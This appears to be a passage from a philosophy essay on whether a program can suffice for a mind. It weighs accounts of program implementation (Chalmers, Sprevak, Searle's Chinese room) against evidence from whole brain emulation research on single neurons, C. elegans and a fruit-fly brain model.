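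This might save computational psychology from Putnam's rock, but it doesn't save strong AI, because Schweizer rejects the sufficiency claim. One of his reasons is that other sciences manage without such claims. Geologists have no tidy sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and he thinks having a mind is likewise a matter of degree. But a category with vague boundaries can still have clear sufficient conditions. For example, no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but having no hair is sufficient for being bald.

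### A shorter list of realisers

The sufficiency claim therefore has a loose reading, on which anything that goes through the right sequence of states has a mind, and a strict one, on which the states must also produce one another in the right way. Putnam's rock is a serious problem only for the loose reading, so supporters of strong AI should adopt the strict one. Another good reason to adopt it is that we wouldn't say a laptop had run a sorting program if a burst of static happened to leave the numbers in its memory in ascending order.

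But each condition on how the states produce one another rules out some systems that could otherwise run the program. Requiring reliable transitions excludes the rock, just as requiring separate parts excluded the dial, and requiring precise timing excluded the people with telephones, from implementing the three-unit circuit.

We could also require the parts to act on one another directly, as neurons do. This would exclude the Chinese room, where the slips of paper affect one another only through the man. It would also exclude an ordinary computer simulating a brain, because the numbers in its memory affect one another only through its processor. Chalmers doesn't require direct action. He concludes that two programs are running in the room, one in the man's brain and one in the paper, and that we should expect two minds.

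Sprevak thinks that Chalmers's definition leaves out the architecture of a computation, meaning its basic operations and how it organises them. A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one square at a time. When Chalmers translates this machine into a combinatorial-state automaton, the head and the tape become entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. The translation gives the same results, but Sprevak argues that it describes a different way of getting them. He holds that whatever runs a Turing machine must work like one, with physically different components for the head and the tape.

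Sprevak makes the same complaint about several models that cognitive scientists use, which have very different architectures. If he is right, a system needs the right architecture to run a program, as well as the right states and transitions, so even fewer systems qualify.

### Programs that the room cannot run

Searle assumes that the man in the Chinese room can run any program. He appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that every algorithm can be carried out by some Turing machine. In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* (2007), Sprevak argues that the thesis doesn't justify this assumption and that the assumption is false. So Searle's argument doesn't rule out that understanding consists in running a program.

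The difference between results and methods helps explain why this might be so. A clerk with a pencil could work out everything a phone app would display, but the clerk's desk couldn't run the app as the phone does. Similarly, a man with a rule book might produce all the right Chinese answers without running the program a Chinese speaker's brain runs. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls this an atypical criticism of Searle because Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room.

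Supporters of strong AI could therefore accept that nothing in Searle's room understands Chinese and still keep their thesis. But Searle could redesign the room to suit their program, with hundreds of clerks working at once if necessary, and ask again whether anything in it understands Chinese. Supporters can't keep answering that the room has the wrong architecture unless they can say what the right one is.

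Any account of what it takes to run a program has to cover emulators, which are programs that imitate one computer on another. People use them to play old video games on modern laptops, and we normally say that the laptop is running the game. If that is literally true, a clerk who imitates a parallel machine may also be running that machine's program. Otherwise, much of what we ordinarily call running a program doesn't literally count as running one.

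### When a condition is really about brains

A condition for running a program can rule out many systems without turning strong AI into a thesis about brains. One useful test is whether we would impose the same condition on programs that have nothing to do with minds. The requirement that a system move reliably from one state to the next passes this test, because we expect the same of anything that sorts cards. Requirements about speed and architecture can also pass if they are part of the program's description.

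Suppose, however, that someone agrees that a laptop runs a sorting program even though its numbers affect one another only through the processor. They also say that a laptop running a brain-level program has no mind because its simulated neurons affect one another in this indirect way. They could make direct connections a requirement of the brain-level program. The laptop would then fail to run it, while chips with the same connections as neurons might succeed. Otherwise, they are saying that the laptop runs the program and has no mind, which is a reason to reject strong AI rather than a stricter version of it.

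Schweizer's constraints on computational theories of the brain fail the test, as he intends. He wants such a theory to match a program's states with states neuroscientists recognise, and to follow the causes they find in brains. He calls these constraints "fundamentally brain-structural rather than computational". He can say so because he doesn't claim that any program is enough for a mind. Supporters of strong AI can't use his constraints to exclude the rock, because they would then be claiming only that the program is enough for a mind when a brain runs it. Searle never denied that brains have minds.

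## How much neural detail a sufficient program would need

So far, the premise that only a brain-level program would suffice has been a supposition. The goal of whole brain emulation is to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it that behaves essentially as the original would. People who pursue this have to decide what to copy, so their evidence bears on the premise, although most of it comes from worms, flies and models of single cells.

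### Where the detail can stop

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches only a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also matches how the system's internal states cause one another, at some chosen level of description.

A footnote makes this more exact. Suppose a brain's next state depends on its input I and its present state x, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state. A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its states can be paired one to one with the brain's and, under that pairing, change by the same rule f.

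Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation is close to Chalmers's account of running a program, and it shares a weakness he found in automata with single-label states. Under this definition, the clerk who looks up the last two signals in a table only simulates the circuit of three nerve cells, but the dial with eight positions would count as emulating it, because its positions match the circuit's eight states one to one. To exclude the dial, we need Chalmers's further requirement that separate parts of the model correspond to separate parts of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom probably take this requirement for granted, since they also describe an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the original.

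Their answer to which properties are relevant depends on an assumption they call scale separation. A system has scale separation if its large-scale behaviour depends on the small-scale details only through a few summary quantities. Physicists can predict how the patterns of light in a laser grow and fade without following its atoms. A programmer can predict what a computer will do from its 1s and 0s, without knowing the exact current in any wire. Turbulent water lacks scale separation. Its small eddies keep affecting the large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately without simulating the small ones too.

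Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the laser, and that at least one level between atoms and the whole brain can be modelled with only a summary of the detail below it. One candidate is the synapse, where a modeller might replace the chemistry with a simple rule for how strongly the synapse passes on a signal and how that strength changes. Another is the level at which a modeller can track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think a cut-off above single neurons, at the small groups of cells called cortical minicolumns, is less likely.

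Which of these is right matters a good deal for the premise. If a model could treat minicolumns as units and still do everything that matters, copying neurons would be unnecessary. If the cut-off is at the synapse, a program can ignore most of a neuron's chemistry but must still include the neurons. If there is no cut-off at all, Sandberg and Bostrom say, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Even then, the sufficiency claim could still be true, provided the underlying physics is computable, because a program that simulated the smallest parts would still be a program. But the thesis would be weak because it would require such a detailed program.

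There is some evidence that small events in the brain can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 study by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons could influence sensory decisions. This makes it risky for a program to average over neurons, but it doesn't show whether a program could average over the molecules inside them.

### Eleven levels

The workshop used a scale of levels that John Fiala, a participant, had introduced. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds something to the one before.

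| Level | What the model includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and the processing of it, as in "classic AI" |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, with the connections between them |
| 3. Analogue network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Also when neurons fire, and the changing states of synapses |
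| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where these complexes are inside the cell |
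| 10. Single molecules | Also the positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Schank's story program and the symbol systems of Newell and Simon belong at level 1. A brain-level program starts at about level 4, where the model includes the timing of neural firing. The premise therefore means that no program at levels 1 to 3 is enough for a mind.

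An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought an emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9, at least initially. Fiala thought level 4 was the coarsest that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account of what ion channels and other molecules contribute would probably require level 6 or finer.

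This was a poll of experts, not an experiment, and one of those experts, Randal Koene, later criticised the workshop's paper. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, he objected that the paper dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It didn't explicitly address how to work out what an unknown system is doing from its inputs and outputs alone, a problem he considered fundamental to how much detail an emulation needs.

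Even if the poll was right, it supports the premise less than it seems to. The participants wanted to copy a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and skills. Strong AI requires only that a program be enough for some mind. Zhang's memories presumably depend on how her neurons are connected, so a program without that information couldn't be a copy of Zhang, but it might still be enough for a different mind. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet have enough experience to know what they can leave out. So the first program to work might copy a lot that a mind doesn't need.

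### What a complete simulation may omit

Ari Schulman raised the same issue in a 2009 post for The New Atlantis, prompted by press reports that researchers had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a computer has to answer four questions:

1. What is the mind's program?
2. What are the basic instructions in which that program is written?
3. Which structure in the brain is the hardware that carries out those instructions?
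4. Which physical properties of the brain can a complete simulation of the mind leave out?

Schulman thought that the cat-brain researchers had decided how much neural detail to represent without giving any reasons. They treated the neuron as the basic unit, ignored everything below it, and represented only its electrical firing. Defenders of such shortcuts say that brains are noisy and full of redundancy, so small errors will cancel out. Schulman replied that they may, but that small errors can also add up, as they do when a computer's processor malfunctions at a low but regular rate.

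His question is a good one, but it seems to assume that the brain has a single basic unit. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation might use different levels of detail for different parts of a system. Perhaps a program could treat neurons in one part of the brain as simple switches but would have to include the internal chemistry of neurons in another. "Copying the brain neuron by neuron" would then describe some parts of the program in too little detail and others in too much.

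Schulman also argued that a perfect low-level model of the brain needn't help us understand the mind. Newton might not have discovered his laws by perfectly simulating a falling apple. Sandberg and Bostrom, the two advocates of emulation, agree, writing that we might learn everything about the brain's components and their interactions "without gaining an insight into how these produce (say) consciousness or intelligence." They count this as an advantage, because engineers could copy a brain before anyone has a theory of the mind. This reverses what Searle called the "whole idea" of strong AI, since emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain but hardly any of the mind.

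### One neuron, several hundred units

Each cell in the three-cell circuit followed a one-line rule. Real neurons are much more complicated, and Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure how much more complicated in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020).

The simplest standard model of a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An artificial neural network with a single hidden unit learned to predict when this model would fire, to within about a millisecond. A much larger network was needed for a detailed model of a cell from a rat's cortex, which included the cell's branching shape, its ion channels and a large number of synapses. The network that worked had seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the model cell's firing very accurately and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage.

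The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptors at some synapses. Their effect depends on the voltage around them and therefore on what neighbouring synapses are doing. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from ELSC, their research centre in Jerusalem, puts the network for one neuron at about 600 to 900 simple artificial units. Human neurons may need more. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested matched a model of a human cell less accurately than a model of a rat cell.

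This result counts against programs that treat each neuron as a simple switch, but it also suggests that a program can leave out much of what goes on inside the neuron. The detailed cell model solves thousands of equations for the voltages in different parts of the cell. The network contains no such equations and runs several orders of magnitude faster, yet it fires at nearly the same times. So to predict when a neuron fires, a program seems able to replace the neuron's internal electrical workings with something quite different.

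In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the network only simulates the cell. But if we replaced every neuron in a model brain with such a network, the result could emulate the brain at the level of neurons, since each network would affect the others as the original neuron did. It would fail to emulate the brain only at a finer level. This is very similar to Chalmers's thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons with chips, and he would expect the mind to survive.

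Beniaguev and colleagues matched their networks to a computer model of a neuron rather than to a living cell, so if the model left out something that matters, such as the nitric oxide that Cao discusses, the networks left it out too. They also tried to match only voltage and firing. Learning involves slower processes, including changes in which genes are active, and a network that predicts the next few milliseconds may leave these out.

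### A worm whose wiring is not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether a map of the connections between neurons is enough, because biologists have had such a map for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues compared the map with how signals actually travel.

Researchers bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, activating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other.

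The team also used the wiring map to build a model that predicted how strongly each neuron would respond. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was very poor. R², a common measure of fit, was below 0. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The fit improved but remained poor when the team adjusted the strength of every connection, and whether it excited or inhibited its target, to suit the measurements.

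Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal to cells they aren't wired to, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The wiring map predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms, though still not well. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons in which a signal passed in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These pairs probably communicate without any wiring, and some such signals took effect in less than a second.

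This should discourage anyone who hoped that a list of neurons and synapses would be enough to specify a brain-level program. However, the missing information may not be very fine-grained. Randi and colleagues best predicted the worm's spontaneous activity with a model that used only their own measurements of how each neuron's activity affects another's. The model has a rule for each pair of neurons and doesn't represent the synapses or neuropeptides that carry signals between them. This favours a program with more connections than the wiring map shows, but not necessarily one that represents molecules. Researchers have also begun to map the worm's wireless connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on the worm's anatomy and gene activity with tests of which neuropeptides act on which receptors.

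Caution is needed because the genetic changes made the worms much less active than normal, and the predictions from wiring depended on assumptions about timing that might be wrong. Randi and colleagues also suggest that signalling by drifting molecules may suit a very small animal. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but their larger brains might make such signals slower or weaker.

### A fly model with one adjustable number

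Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had much more success with wiring. They modelled 127,400 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, all following the same rule. Each neuron's voltage drifts back to a resting value and rises or falls when connected neurons fire, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The model combines a map of the connections in a real fly's brain with predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The researchers could freely choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse's effect on the next cell.

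When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to feed. The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether a motor neuron that helps lift the proboscis fired. At a typical level of stimulation, it fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So the model's success depended on the fly's actual wiring.

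They also tested the model on living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, to see whether the fly would lift its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for about 87% of them. Still, the model identified 10 of those 14 types, while constant guessing would have identified none.

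The model also made at least one surprising prediction. Earlier work had suggested that a certain group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in real flies, feeding was suppressed there too. Overall, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% if the test of 106 cell types is excluded.

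The model gets these results although it leaves out the shapes of neurons, the fly's overall internal state, direct electrical connections between cells, and signalling by neuropeptides. This is good evidence that a sufficient program could simplify what happens inside each neuron, but not that it could do without neurons, because the model has one unit for every neuron in the map and fails if the connections are wrong. Supporters of the premise can therefore accept the fly results, because they said that the program must copy the brain neuron by neuron, and the model does so, though crudely.

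The fly and worm results conflict less than they first seem to, because the two studies tried to predict different things. Shiu and colleagues studied two well-understood fly circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, and most of their predictions concerned whether a neuron would respond or matter at all. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head, which is much harder. As the worm results would lead us to expect, one of the fly model's failures concerned a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model will do badly on circuits where such signals are important.

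The same method may not work for a human brain. The fly model uses simple neurons that a single artificial unit can imitate, whereas the detailed rat cell took hundreds of units to imitate. Lifting a proboscis is also much simpler than understanding a story about a hamburger.

### No agreement on the necessary details

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of several flies, and computers can run very simplified models with about as many neurons as a human brain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron. The largest sample of human tissue mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

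The reviewers say a faithful emulation might need biological details such as particular proteins, direct electrical connections, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They call the question of which details it does need a "central, unresolved question" and regard it as purely empirical. They propose starting with more detail than necessary, by collecting everything researchers can about the wiring, molecules and activity of individual worms, flies and young zebrafish, and using the data to find out which factors are essential. Researchers could, for example, remove a single kind of detail from a working model and check whether its predictions get worse.

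That seems a sensible way to find out what a brain needs to behave as it does. It might also show what a mind needs, but that depends on what the researchers measure.

### Neurons fire, but is anyone there?

All these experiments measured behaviour or neural activity. Beniaguev and colleagues predicted voltages and firing, Randi and colleagues recorded the activity of the worms' neurons, and Shiu and colleagues watched flies extend their proboscises. None of them tried to find out whether their models had minds, and it is hard to see how they could have.

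Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", a model that has the same kind of experiences as the original brain, among the possible successes of brain emulation, but they set it aside because of the conceptual difficulties. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave questions about consciousness out of their review.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Searle would not be persuaded, because he expected a detailed enough model to behave like a brain without having a mind. If an emulation of Zhang talked about her childhood, both Searle and Chalmers could say that they had predicted it.

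Functionalists can make better use of the experiments, because they hold that a detail can't affect a belief without affecting the belief's role. For them, evidence that a coarse model reproduces a brain's activity would also be evidence that the model has the brain's beliefs. But this argument assumes functionalism, so it can't convince anyone who thinks, as Block suggests, that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms that play the roles.

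The opposite inference is also unreliable. If some detail makes a large difference to what a brain does, it doesn't follow that a program without that detail would have no mind. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably correspond to "a severely confused mind", unable to form new long-term memories. They don't draw this conclusion from the example, but on their description the emulation would still have a mind, even though it would fail as a copy of a healthy person. Some people with brain damage can't form new memories either, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

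A faithful emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a sufficient program. Randi and colleagues show that wiring alone doesn't predict a worm's activity, which is a reason to include more than its wiring in a copy of the worm. Their finding doesn't settle whether a simpler program would be enough for whatever mind a worm has, if it has one.

### Abilities without neurons

The premise that a sufficient program must copy a human brain could mean that no other program could do what people do. It could also mean that no other program could be enough for a mind, whatever else it could do.

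Current AI systems are strong evidence against the claim about abilities. They hold conversations, answer questions about stories and write working computer programs, and their designers did not copy anyone's neurons to achieve this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains, despite the similar terminology. A "neuron" in an artificial neural network is a simple unit, and it took several hundred of them to imitate the model of one rat cell.

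A supporter of the premise could point out that people still do some things better, or that these systems learned from text people wrote. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A brain emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

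This is a good reason to think that we can't copy a person from her diary. It gives less support to the premise that a sufficient program must copy a human brain, because a machine can have abilities without having someone else's memories. Learning from human writing isn't copying a brain either, since people learn a great deal from books without copying their authors' neurons.

The claim about minds is much harder to settle. Someone who accepts it can agree that AI systems converse fluently but deny that they understand anything, as Searle would. Good answers alone don't prove that they do, as Block's conversation machine illustrates. But nobody could build a table like Block's, so an actual AI system has to work out its answers somehow. A functionalist like Rey would then ask whether it does so in anything like the right way, for example by drawing conclusions and making decisions in light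 of its goals. If some system did, Rey would have good reason to credit it with thoughts and reject the premise. Searle and Block would not, because they doubt that the right processing is enough for thought.

But people who doubt this have no special reason to accept the premise either. Defending it as a claim about minds requires arguing both that a program can be enough for a mind and that every program coarser than a map of the neurons leaves out something a mind needs. Experiments on worms, flies and model neurons can show which details affect what a nervous system does, but nobody has yet found a way to infer the second claim from such results.
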